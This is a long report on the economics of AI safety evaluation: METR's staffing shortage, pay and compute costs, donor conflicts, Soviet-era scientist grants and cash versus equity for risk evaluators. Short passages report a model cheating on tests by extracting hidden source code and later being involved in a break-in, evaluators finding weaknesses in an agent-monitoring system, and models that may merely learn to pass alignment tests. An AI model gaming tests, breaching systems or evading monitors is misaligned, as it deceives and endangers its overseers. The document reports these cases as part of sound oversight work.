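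A capability researcher who became a MATS resident would probably take a large pay cut and have to find another job within two years. A tenured professor has better job security than anyone in the table, but getting tenure takes years.

Government institutes can offer access to models that most universities can't. *Locked Down*, by Leicht, names the UK AI Security Institute alongside Anthropic and OpenAI as having access to models above a certain level of danger, while everyone else has to wait. Government institutes usually pay on civil-service scales, which rarely reach METR's maximum pay even with extra allowances for technical staff. More of these jobs are coming, as LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up a similar institute.

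Nonprofit laboratories such as LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 to develop a safer kind of AI, need computing power to train models as well as test them. Safety start-ups can offer their staff shares, but frontier companies are among their most obvious customers, so the staff may still gain from those companies' growth.

### Why METR is short of people

Chris Painter, METR's president, says its pay is close to the frontier companies' except that it doesn't include shares. METR's top salary is higher than Anthropic's average cash cost per employee, but only about 40% of the average total cost once share awards are included. METR can't offer shares in the companies it studies, because its evaluators need to be independent of them. Its mission may not make up for the lower pay either, since people in the Swiss experiments didn't accept less money for doing good.

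METR may have enough money to hire at its current salaries, as Barnes says, but not enough to pay the salaries that would fill the jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it pays all 35 staff $500,000 and that five more people would come for $1 million. If it paid everyone $1 million, the newcomers would cost $5 million and the raises another $17.5 million, which is $4.5 million for each extra person. It could pay only the newcomers more, but their colleagues might resent it. In an earlier advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR gave a range of $250,000 to $450,000 but was open to "paying much higher" for exceptional researchers.

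METR has raised its maximum salary by about 80% since it offered $158,000 to $276,000 in an advertisement that mentions Anthropic's 2023 safety policy as recent. In an undated post from before the Business Insider interview, Barnes wrote that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree, especially given the "skyrocketing comp" at AI companies. The shortage has continued despite METR's raises, but AI companies were raising their pay too, so this doesn't show that pay no longer matters.

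Plenty of people want to enter the field. cleverhack relays an estimate that selective full-time programmes accept 3–10% of applicants, and that Anthropic's fellowship accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000. METR is advertising for someone who can judge researchers' work on a range of problems and "catch things going wrong early", which most of these applicants can't yet do. People learn to do that by working with someone who already can. If every experienced researcher trained one newcomer a year, a team would take a little over three years to grow tenfold, and its best people would have much less time for research in the meantime.

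Many people with the relevant experience work at frontier companies. About 1,300 employees had signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI when Business Insider's report came out. If 3% of them joined METR, its staff would more than double. Not all the signatories have the right skills, but METR needs only a few dozen people.

METR mostly seems to lack experienced people willing to give up company shares. It could test this by offering a few jobs at $1 million and counting the qualified applicants. If there were hardly any, METR would do better to spend donations on training than on higher salaries.

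Pay is only part of Painter's explanation. He also thinks more company staff might join, even without shares, if there were a clear system of regulation. Regulation could give evaluators legal authority and a career that doesn't depend on next year's donations. It might also make the job more prestigious, although METR already has some prestige. TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2026) names METR's founder as one of the 100 most influential people in AI, and METR lists Painter's testimony to the US Senate among its recent work. It is less clear that a junior evaluator gains much standing from this.

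### Computing power for a team of 35

Matching an OpenAI researcher's use of AI would cost more than METR's top salary. At $2,400 a day for 250 working days a year, each researcher would use $600,000 worth of AI. For a team of 35, that is $21 million a year, or $30.7 million if the daily figure also applies to weekends and holidays. METR lists 27 technical staff, and buying AI only for them would cost $16.2 million a year.

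Any such figure goes out of date quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's median researcher was using just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, which would have cost a team of 35 about $5.3 million a year. The bill had quadrupled by October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same pace in OpenAI's data on its researchers. This pace can't last long, because after another year of monthly doubling the median researcher would be using almost $10 million of AI a day. But even two more doublings would bring the cost for 35 people to $84 million a year.

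OpenAI pays less than list prices because it runs its own models at cost. METR also pays less, because AI companies give it a large amount of free use. That makes METR's work affordable but leaves it dependent on the companies it studies, which could end the free use at any time. METR also doesn't necessarily need as much AI as OpenAI. A researcher who can use agents freely may waste a lot of that use, so $2,400 of AI may not produce $2,400 worth of useful research.

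However, the figure covers only running AI agents. A researcher who wants to train models, for example to compare the same model with and without a safety method, also needs chips for that.

The gap in computing power is widest for newcomers. MATS provides $2,000 a week for computing, a sixth of what the median OpenAI researcher used in a five-day week.

Matching both Anthropic's average pay and OpenAI's use of AI would cost about $1.9 million a year per person, or $66 million for 35 people. Few nonprofits could afford this, but it is less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every day and a half in the first half of 2026. A government or a group of large donors could pay for several such teams, but could do much less for the thousands of other researchers who might want to leave capability work.

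### Staying in a university

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas make the case for universities. Both have seen colleagues leave for AI companies. They worry that AI expertise, and the power that comes with it, is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower". Society then risks losing the people who know enough to govern what the companies build.

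Their argument is also relevant to METR's shortage. When a professor joins a company, the rest of the field loses both that researcher and the students they would have trained, some of whom might have become evaluators.

The usual reply is that outsiders can't study models they can't use. Chandar and Frazier acknowledge that company staff have models months ahead of the public ones. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that its AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. A university researcher with weaker agents may therefore work more slowly, on models that are already out of date.

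METR's work in 2026 shows why early access matters. In June its staff tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that the model cheated repeatedly on difficult tests, in some cases by extracting hidden source code to find the answers. They reported this to OpenAI before the release. In July the model was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. The early warning didn't prevent the break-in, but a researcher who had to wait for the public version would have had much less time to give one.

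Lack of access hurts research on some subjects more than others. Public models are enough for a lot of work on how AI affects jobs or what the law should require of developers, but not for finding out whether the newest model hides its intentions. Universities could narrow the gap by arranging short visits to companies. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new weaknesses. A professor could do the same and keep a university post, as long as a company agreed to the visit and let the professor publish the results.

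Leicht thinks the current division of access is temporary and expects dangerous models to spread. If they do, university researchers will eventually be able to study them, but people who want to misuse them will also have access.

### Where the money comes from

METR relies mainly on donations and has never accepted money from AI companies. It received its first large grant through the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

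METR's *Why donate?* also rules out any gift made by an employee of a frontier company or at an employee's direction. In the earlier post, Barnes was open to such gifts if they made up less than half of METR's funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. The stricter rule excludes some of the people most likely to give, since many frontier employees worry about AI and own shares that have risen enormously in value.

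Other organisations rely much more on a single donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $47.8 million since June 2022, which is 96% of the total for listed donations with a stated amount. Its October 2026 grant of $22.7 million would pay for about a year of AI use for 35 people, if each used AI at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher.

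Much of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, claims that Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares, which were worth $500 million early in 2025 and now make up most of its portfolio. Bass concludes that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. If the claim about the shares is correct, it matters a great deal for safety funding, but the conclusion about METR doesn't follow. METR lists neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its supporters.

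The list does include pooled funds, which combine money from many donors and make the original source hard to trace. It also includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps many such connections and finds a common pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), adds that the evaluators' own standard for independence allows their donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

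Bak-Coleman expects defenders to answer that some of these billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. The donors can then no longer profit from the shares, but the charity's budget still rises and falls with the share price. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $7 billion in one AI company, and gives away 5% of its wealth each year. If the shares lose 80% of their value, its annual giving falls from $500 million to $220 million. Epoch AI has a smaller exposure of this kind because it invests part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

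A safety researcher at a nonprofit may therefore still gain when frontier companies succeed, though much less directly than an employee with shares. A limit on AI development may also reduce safety funding by lowering the companies' share prices. The cut would do less damage than it seems, because lower share prices would also reduce the pay that nonprofits have to compete with, and computing would probably get cheaper.

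Customers are another source of money. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including developing the mathematics test FrontierMath for OpenAI. It openly says that many of its projects may help advance AI, and that it chooses them to improve public understanding. A job outside the frontier companies can therefore involve capability spillover too, and a researcher who wants to avoid it has to look at the particular projects.

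### Jobs created by law

A law can create demand for evaluators that doesn't depend on a donor's wealth or a company's goodwill. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Congress was also discussing a bill to require outside safety audits that summer.

Even a few audits could take up a lot of staff. To use invented numbers, if ten developers each needed 20 people for three months a year, the audits would take 50 person-years of work annually, more than METR's entire staff could provide. A court or regulator might accept a much lighter audit, but a thorough one would need the kind of people METR already can't find.

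Under an audit requirement, audit firms would have to compete for evaluators, and developers would presumably pay the bill. Evaluators' salaries should then rise, and experienced company staff would have more reason to move to audit firms. But in the first years the firms might recruit mostly from METR and the government institutes, which would fill the new jobs without adding to the number of evaluators. A requirement that begins in 2028 leaves about a year to train more, so donors who want good audits have a reason to pay for that training now.

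## Paying scientists to leave dangerous work

Instead of training new evaluators, funders could pay experienced researchers to leave capability work. Western governments tried something similar after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. They feared that former Soviet nuclear, chemical and biological weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to hostile states or terrorists, so they funded civilian research to keep those scientists busy at home.

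Many Soviet scientists badly needed the money. Russia's science budget fell roughly tenfold between 1991 and 1999, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Science in the New Russia*. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, reports that by 1996 staff at the country's second-largest nuclear research centre had gone more than five months without pay and were "close to starvation".

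### Grants for weapons scientists

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center, which began work in 1994. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) reports that teams competed for its grants to do non-military research, most of it with commercial uses, and that every team had to include some weapons researchers. By December 2007 the centre had spent $785.2 million on 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants. It also offered travel grants, training and help with patents.

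That comes to about $305,000 per project and $11,300 per participant over almost 14 years. The centre paid participants directly, instead of through their institutes. It could audit projects and visit laboratories to confirm that a team was doing the civilian work it had promised, but these checks didn't allow it to find out what team members did with the rest of their time.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that the centre could not stop determined espionage by itself. A scientist can pass on secrets without emigrating, either during a trip abroad or over the internet. One or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do a lot of damage. The centre could only make scientists less desperate for other work.

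### Who would work for a hostile state

The US State Department paid for a survey to find out whether the centre's grants were working. Between November 2002 and January 2003, interviewers questioned 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at Russian institutes. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) report that a fifth of them would consider working in a "rogue" state.

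A summary of a lecture on the same survey, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that 21% of the scientists surveyed would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had never applied or had been turned down. Scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to go than the others.

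If the grants caused the whole difference, they changed the minds of 13 in every 100 recipients. The centre spent an average of $11,300 per participant, so each change of mind would have cost about $87,000, less than Anthropic now spends on an average employee in a month.

But the grants may have done much less than this. Scientists with friends and collaborators in the West were probably more likely to win a Western grant, and less likely to want a job in North Korea with or without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of well-connected scientists and 32% of the rest would consider going, and that grants change nobody's mind. If 74% of grant holders and 26% of other scientists are well connected, a survey will find that 12% of grant holders would consider going, compared with 25% of the others.

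If the difference existed only because energetic, capable people win grants, scientists with Russian grants should also have been less willing to go. According to Ball and Gerber's conference paper on the survey, they weren't. This makes talent alone a less likely explanation, but Western contacts could still explain the result, since scientists didn't need them to win Russian grants. Russian grants also tended to be small.

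The interviews may also have widened the gap. Interviewers told the scientists that the study would evaluate Western aid programmes and look for ways to improve them, so anyone who hoped for another grant had a reason to give a reassuring answer.

The survey also missed many of the people who worried Western governments most. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy kept the researchers out of its institutes, and the researchers left all formerly closed weapons sites out of the main survey. In 2004 they obtained 600 interviews at eleven closed biological institutes, but only by letting the institutes' employees ask the questions. Even at the open institutes, interviewers had to replace 130 of the scientists first selected, because those scientists were working abroad or far away. Anyone who had already left for a hostile state would have been in that group.

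Scientists who consider a job also may not take it. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets so far, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. The grants may have helped limit defections, but perhaps few scientists would have defected even without them.

If the grants did work, they probably did so more by giving scientists an income than by appealing to their consciences. Gerber and Ball had earlier held four discussion groups with physicists funded by the centre. Two of the groups rejected the idea that scientists are responsible for how others use their work, and one of these compared a scientist to a prostitute who does whatever clients will pay for.

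### What a year's salary bought

A private programme from the same period gives much better evidence about cause and effect. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to support former Soviet scientists. The next year his foundation offered scientists doing basic research $500 each, about a year's salary. Applicants needed at least three papers in approved journals since 1988 and had to declare that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, though nobody checked whether they did.

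*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) used the three-paper rule to estimate what the grants achieved. A physicist with two papers from 1992 and one from 1988 could get a grant, but a physicist whose earlier paper was from 1987 could not. The two are otherwise very similar, so a sharp difference in their later careers is probably due to the money.

Scientists just above the cut-off were only about 15 percentage points more likely to have a grant than those just below it, because some eligible scientists never applied and the records contain some errors. Those just above the cut-off published about 0.4 more papers each between 1994 and 1997. If the grants caused the whole difference, each grant produced 0.4 / 0.15, or about 2.7, extra papers. The main estimate in Ganguli's 2011 working paper is lower, at 1.9 extra papers, but that is still more than the 1.7 papers that scientists just below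 the cut-off published on average.

The grants also kept people in science, which Ganguli measured by whether they were still publishing. About half of the scientists just below the cut-off published anything between 1998 and 2002. A single $500 grant raised that share by 40 percentage points.

In Moscow, however, the grants had no detectable effect on whether people stayed in science. Living costs were higher there, and scientists had better jobs available outside science and more chances of other funding. The grants did seem to make Moscow scientists less likely to emigrate. The foundation's separate grants of $1,000 for the teams of leading scientists seem to have made the team leaders more likely to emigrate, perhaps because the money kept their careers going until a foreign job came up.

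Soros's programme helped people carry on with research they already wanted to do. Persuading them to take up a different subject is harder.

### The price of a new topic

The best estimate of what it costs to redirect scientists comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), a study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH lets most applicants choose their own topics, but it sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. Myers studied which scientists applied for this money and concluded that "the switching costs of science are large".

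Myers compared the text of each call for proposals with each scientist's earlier papers to measure how far the scientist would have to move from their past work. If scientists apply for unfamiliar work only when it offers much more money, changing topic must be hard for them. The data covered about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call. In one version of the analysis, reported in the study's online appendix, a scientist whose past work was one standard deviation closer to the topic was 0.175 percentage points more likely to apply. One standard deviation more money raised the chance by 0.041 points. Both effects are small because the average chance of applying was 0.055%, but the effect of familiarity was about four times that of money.

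The main estimate is that a scientist wants four times as much grant money to move one standard deviation further from their past work, which is a smaller move than it sounds. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An obvious next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in the same species. Testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, in these monkeys would be one standard deviation further away, and the virologist would want about four times the expected funding to choose it. An early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the difference at an extra $1 million a year.

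Scientists would expect more money for a bigger change in their research. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. Scientists who won the targeted grants shifted towards the requested topics, but the shift faded after four to five years. Myers knew of no grant that paid scientists only to change their laboratory's focus, with no expectation of papers.

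These sums pay for research, so they don't show how much personal income it would take to persuade a scientist to change topic. A virologist can't keep an NIH grant as income, and might switch for a much smaller raise. Targeted grants may also be better value than the switching costs suggest, because Myers found that they may attract more productive scientists.

### Applying this to frontier researchers

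The Soviet programmes were cheap because the scientists' employers had almost stopped paying them. Frontier AI researchers can instead stay in some of the best-paid jobs in the world, so they are much harder to buy out than even the scientists in Moscow, whom $500 did not keep in science. Paying Anthropic's average staff cost of nearly $1.3 million to each of the first 1,134 people who signed the July 2026 statement would cost about $1.5 billion a year. The International Science and Technology Center spent about half that amount in total on 69,218 participants over almost 14 years.

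A programme for frontier researchers could be much smaller and still be useful. If 30 researchers each needed $800,000 a year on top of a nonprofit salary to match their previous pay, the top-ups would cost $24 million a year. But the companies could raise their offers in response or hire replacements, which the bankrupt Soviet weapons institutes could not do. Russia eventually left the centre, and WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* gives the commercial success of the country's nuclear industry as one of several reasons. Outside money is much less attractive when the original employer is doing well, as frontier companies already are.

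Changing topic could cost less in AI than in medicine. Some of the costs in Myers's study come from laboratory equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000. An engineer who moves from pretraining to safety research can use the same kind of chips and much of the same code. Specialised knowledge is harder to transfer. Somebody who has spent five years making training cheaper may know little about how to study whether a model is deceptive, and may not enjoy that work.

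If familiarity matters as much to AI researchers as it did to the NIH's applicants, the easiest safety jobs to fill will be those closest to capability research. A pretraining engineer would probably move to a pretraining-safety team for much less money than to a project on the theory of deception. But work in those jobs is also more likely to advance capabilities, so a funder who wants to reduce that risk may have to choose less familiar projects and pay more per person.

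It would also have to keep paying, because the changes in Myers's study wore off within about five years, and a one-year fellowship might only give a capability researcher an interesting break. Longer funding might also reduce the pressure to work fast. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American academics how they would respond to hypothetical grants, and found that longer and larger grants made them care less about speed. Longer grants also made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. These are survey answers from people outside the race between AI companies.

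A programme that pays people to leave capability research could also encourage others to enter it. If two years at a frontier company made someone eligible for a generous safety grant, some graduates would take the frontier job first. This risk was lower in Russia, where the Soviet state had already trained the weapons experts and science was attracting few new recruits. Soros's rule counted papers going back to 1988, so nobody could start publishing in order to qualify. A safety fund could likewise limit its grants to people who were doing capability research before it announced the grants.

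Success would also mean something different for AI research than for weapons work. One defector with weapons secrets can be enough to cause a disaster, so a programme that leaves 12% of scientists willing to defect is still a worry. Much AI capability research is cumulative, so persuading a tenth of the best researchers to stop might slow it a little. Stolen model files or a secret training method are more like weapons secrets, because a single person could pass them on.

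The Soviet evidence would become much more relevant if AI investment collapsed or automation sharply reduced researchers' pay. Frontier companies would then lay off people who know how to build dangerous systems, and some of those still willing to pay for that knowledge might be less careful than their old employers. Modest grants could matter a great deal to these researchers, as they did to scientists outside Moscow in 1993, but the money would have to arrive quickly. Soros's foundation used a simple publication count instead of a panel of reviewers, which let it pay its first grants within four months of announcing them.

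## Company shares, cash and the independence of risk evaluators

Frontier researchers are hard to buy out partly because much of their pay comes in company shares, some of which they lose if they leave. Safety staff also receive shares, so the people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release grow richer when the company's releases succeed.

### How a share award works

Employees usually start with a promise of shares, either as stock units, which each later turn into one share, or as options, which let the employee buy shares later at a price fixed at the start. The promised shares become the employee's own over a vesting schedule, which commonly lasts four years at American technology companies. Many start-ups release nothing until the employee has stayed a full year.

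Suppose a researcher receives 4,000 stock units when a share is worth $300, a total of $1.2 million. After 18 months, 1,500 units have vested. If the researcher resigns at that point, they keep those units and lose the other 2,500, much as Jacob Coxon forfeited shares by leaving Anthropic. If the share price has doubled by then, the lost units are worth $1.5 million, more than the whole award's original value.

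Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private. Employees have to wait for the company to arrange a sale to investors, often with a limit on how much each person can sell. A stock-market listing, for which Anthropic has filed a prospectus, lets employees sell to anyone, usually after a wait of about six months. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta can already sell their shares this way because Google's parent company and Meta are listed.

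A stock market listing makes evaluators somewhat more independent, since they can sell their shares once vested. It doesn't help with unvested shares. Evaluators may also learn of a worrying test result before investors do, and insider-trading law can then stop them from selling until the result is public.

At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's share awards average about $830,000 a year per employee, so a four-year award is initially worth about $3.3 million. If Bass's figures for Good Ventures' stake are right, and the foundation neither bought nor sold shares, Anthropic's share price has risen about 14-fold since early 2025. An award worth $800,000 then would be worth about $11 million now.

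### What it costs to recommend a delay

If a safety evaluator with $3 million in unvested shares recommends delaying a model and the delay lowers the share price by 5%, the evaluator loses $150,000, while a colleague paid only in cash loses nothing.

The real loss could be smaller. The evaluator can't sell unvested shares, so a fall in price that reverses before they vest costs the evaluator nothing. Managers may also ignore the recommendation. If the evaluator expects them to follow it half the time, the expected loss is $75,000.

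The example also leaves out how an accident would affect the share price. Suppose that releasing the model now has a 2% chance of causing an accident that wipes out 80% of the share price, and that a delay would prevent it. The release then costs the evaluator an expected 0.02 × 0.8 × $3 million, or $48,000, much less than the $150,000 cost of the delay. The evaluator gains financially from a delay only if the chance of an accident is above 0.05 / 0.8, or 6.25%.

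If the accident could kill thousands of people, most of those people would want the company to wait even if the risk were far below 6.25%. Shares give evaluators a reason to prevent accidents that would hurt the company, but only in proportion to the company's own loss. If an accident killed everyone, neither shares nor cash would be worth anything, so the form of pay doesn't affect how much an evaluator fears it.

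Cash doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either, because the company still decides on raises and dismissals. If a harsh report raises the chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, and the evaluator's next-best job pays $300,000 a year less, the report costs the evaluator an expected $30,000 in the first year. That is a fifth of the loss on the shares, and an evaluator with shares would face both losses.

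### The case for cash

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 forum post, argues that almost everyone responsible for sounding the alarm at AI companies stands to lose huge sums by doing so, and that companies could avoid this by paying them in cash. In the discussion that followed, the most likely candidates for cash pay were company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

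One objection was that AI companies don't have the cash to replace employees' shares. A participant estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares, so paying a thousand of them cash instead of shares would cost about $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks, and that a successful company can sell more shares to investors and pay its staff with the proceeds.

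This objection is weak for a company of Anthropic's present size. Replacing the average share award for 50 evaluators would cost about $42 million a year, or 0.6% of its staff costs. One participant wanted to take shares away from all technical and policy staff, so that fewer influential people had a reason to misjudge the danger. Replacing every Anthropic employee's shares would cost about $4.4 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what the company was spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

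It may be harder to persuade evaluators to accept the exchange. Someone who expects the shares to double won't want to trade $830,000 in shares for the same amount in cash. But the people most likely to refuse are those most optimistic about the company, and an evaluation team might be better without some of them. A company would also have to deal with shares that people already own. A pretraining researcher who joins the evaluation team with $5 million in shares still has a conflict of interest, however the new job pays. One participant pointed out that special pay rules would make it harder for people to move in and out of the role.

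The objection participants took most seriously was that evaluators should have as much to lose as everyone else. If a warning costs the evaluator $150,000, colleagues have good reason to believe it is sincere. They may also listen more readily to someone they see as one of their own than to a member of a rival "AI safety" tribe.

Cash therefore helps only if the extra warnings it encourages outweigh those that managers ignore because they trust the evaluators less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company builds ten dangerous models. Evaluators with shares warn about six of them, and managers act on 90% of the warnings, which stops 5.4 models on average. Evaluators with cash warn about nine, but managers act on only 60% of the warnings, which also stops 5.4. If evaluators with shares warned about fewer than six, cash would be better. Nobody has measured how often evaluators stay quiet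 or how often managers ignore them, and the participant who raised the objection still favoured cash.

That conclusion seems right, partly because the managers who receive the warning usually own shares too. An evaluator's sacrifice may convince them that the danger is real, but they would still lose as much by acting on the warning. Paying evaluators in cash doesn't remove this larger conflict of interest.

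### Rules instead of trust

Another participant thought the debate about loyalty and sacrifice was backwards. In their view, an evaluator should estimate the risk as objectively as possible, and the company should then take actions it had chosen beforehand. If the outcome depends on how much the evaluator sacrificed to give the warning, the company's way of managing risk is already broken. The reply was that it probably is, and that good rules are hard to write in advance.

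Anthropic's experience supports the reply that someone still has to judge whether a model has crossed a line, however carefully the company drew it. The company has an early-warning threshold for the danger that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

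Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to expect more such cases. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. Rules can stop a company from ignoring a clear result, but an independent evaluator is still needed when the result is unclear.

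Some participants wanted evaluators to keep a stake in the future, but a different one. One worried that people paid entirely up front no longer depend on how things turn out. Deferred pay, which a company can withhold if the work turns out badly, would partly meet this concern. Another suggestion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. It would be hard to tell when that had happened, and windfall equity wouldn't help an evaluator who needed money sooner.

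A third idea was to pay evaluators nothing until they had proved a danger, and then give them an enormous prize. Critics answered that this would exclude competent people without other income, and that anyone willing to work unpaid might be getting money from somewhere else. A prize would also reward the wrong outcome, because if a company heeds a warning and cancels the model, the accident that would have proved the evaluator right never happens.

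### Giving the gain away

Employees can try to remove the conflict themselves. While applying for several jobs, one safety researcher promised to donate any pay from a frontier company above what a less lucrative job would have paid. The researcher also made the promise to several close friends or relatives, and later invited anyone to ask about it in public. The researcher had not expected the promise to matter, but the frontier job became much less appealing almost immediately, before any company had made an offer.

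One person's account of their own feelings can't show how common this is, but it suggests that people can be wrong when they say money doesn't influence them. The promise is easy to try before accepting an offer.

Suppose the researcher could earn $300,000 elsewhere and instead gets Anthropic's average of about $450,000 in cash and $830,000 in shares. The promise would send the other $980,000 a year to charity. A 5% fall in the value of one year's shares would then cost the charities $41,500 and the researcher nothing. But a researcher who cares about those charities might still want the share price to rise. The promise also gets harder to keep as the shares rise in value, since giving away $11 million is a much bigger sacrifice than giving away $800,000.

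A legally binding gift solves the second problem. The employee can transfer vested shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor can recommend grants but never take the money back. The employee still keeps the influence and reputation that come with giving away a fortune. Unvested shares are the bigger obstacle, because the employee doesn't own them yet and can only promise to donate them.

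A blind trust has a similar limitation. The owner hands investments to a trustee, who can sell them and buy others without telling the owner. An evaluator who puts $3 million of one company's shares into a trust knows what it holds until the trustee sells them. The trustee could sell even while the evaluator knew about secret test results, but the trust couldn't normally include unvested shares. To make an evaluator independent of those, the company has to replace them with cash.

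### Evaluators on someone else's payroll

Evaluators can also work inside a company while another organisation employs them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team the kind of access an employee has. It also wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee.

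A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside OpenAI: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project to check whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

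The table gives the terms of three of these arrangements.

| Evaluator | Access | What the company provides | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Workspace, equipment and free AI use, but no payment | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can redact sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Tools and computing power | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
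| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses | Workspace, devices and computing power, but no payment | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

These terms give evaluators more freedom than earlier ones did. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI offered to pay every outside assessor, whatever the result, but kept the right to review and approve what they published. As late as October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes were working under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything.

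OpenAI still gives less access than Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that Sam Altman promised employee-level access in September, and Transluce confirms that its own access is not comparable. Transluce's staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and which staff can come. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both organisations can tell the public how such limits affected their conclusions, and Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

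Goodfire's position is more awkward. It studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If an evaluator's owners might sell it to the company it evaluates, it has a conflict of interest even if nobody there owns shares in that company.

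Individual evaluators may have similar hopes. Suppose one earns $500,000 at a nonprofit and has a 20% chance of getting a $1.3 million job at the company next year. If a harsh report ruined that chance, the evaluator would lose an expected $160,000 in the first year alone, slightly more than the loss on shares in the earlier example. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. A ban on joining the company for two years after an assessment would remove most of the incentive to soften a report, but it might make recruiting harder for nonprofits.

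### Whether outsiders speak up

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but wrote that the company's own evidence was inadequate to establish it. METR expected Anthropic to revise its report in response.

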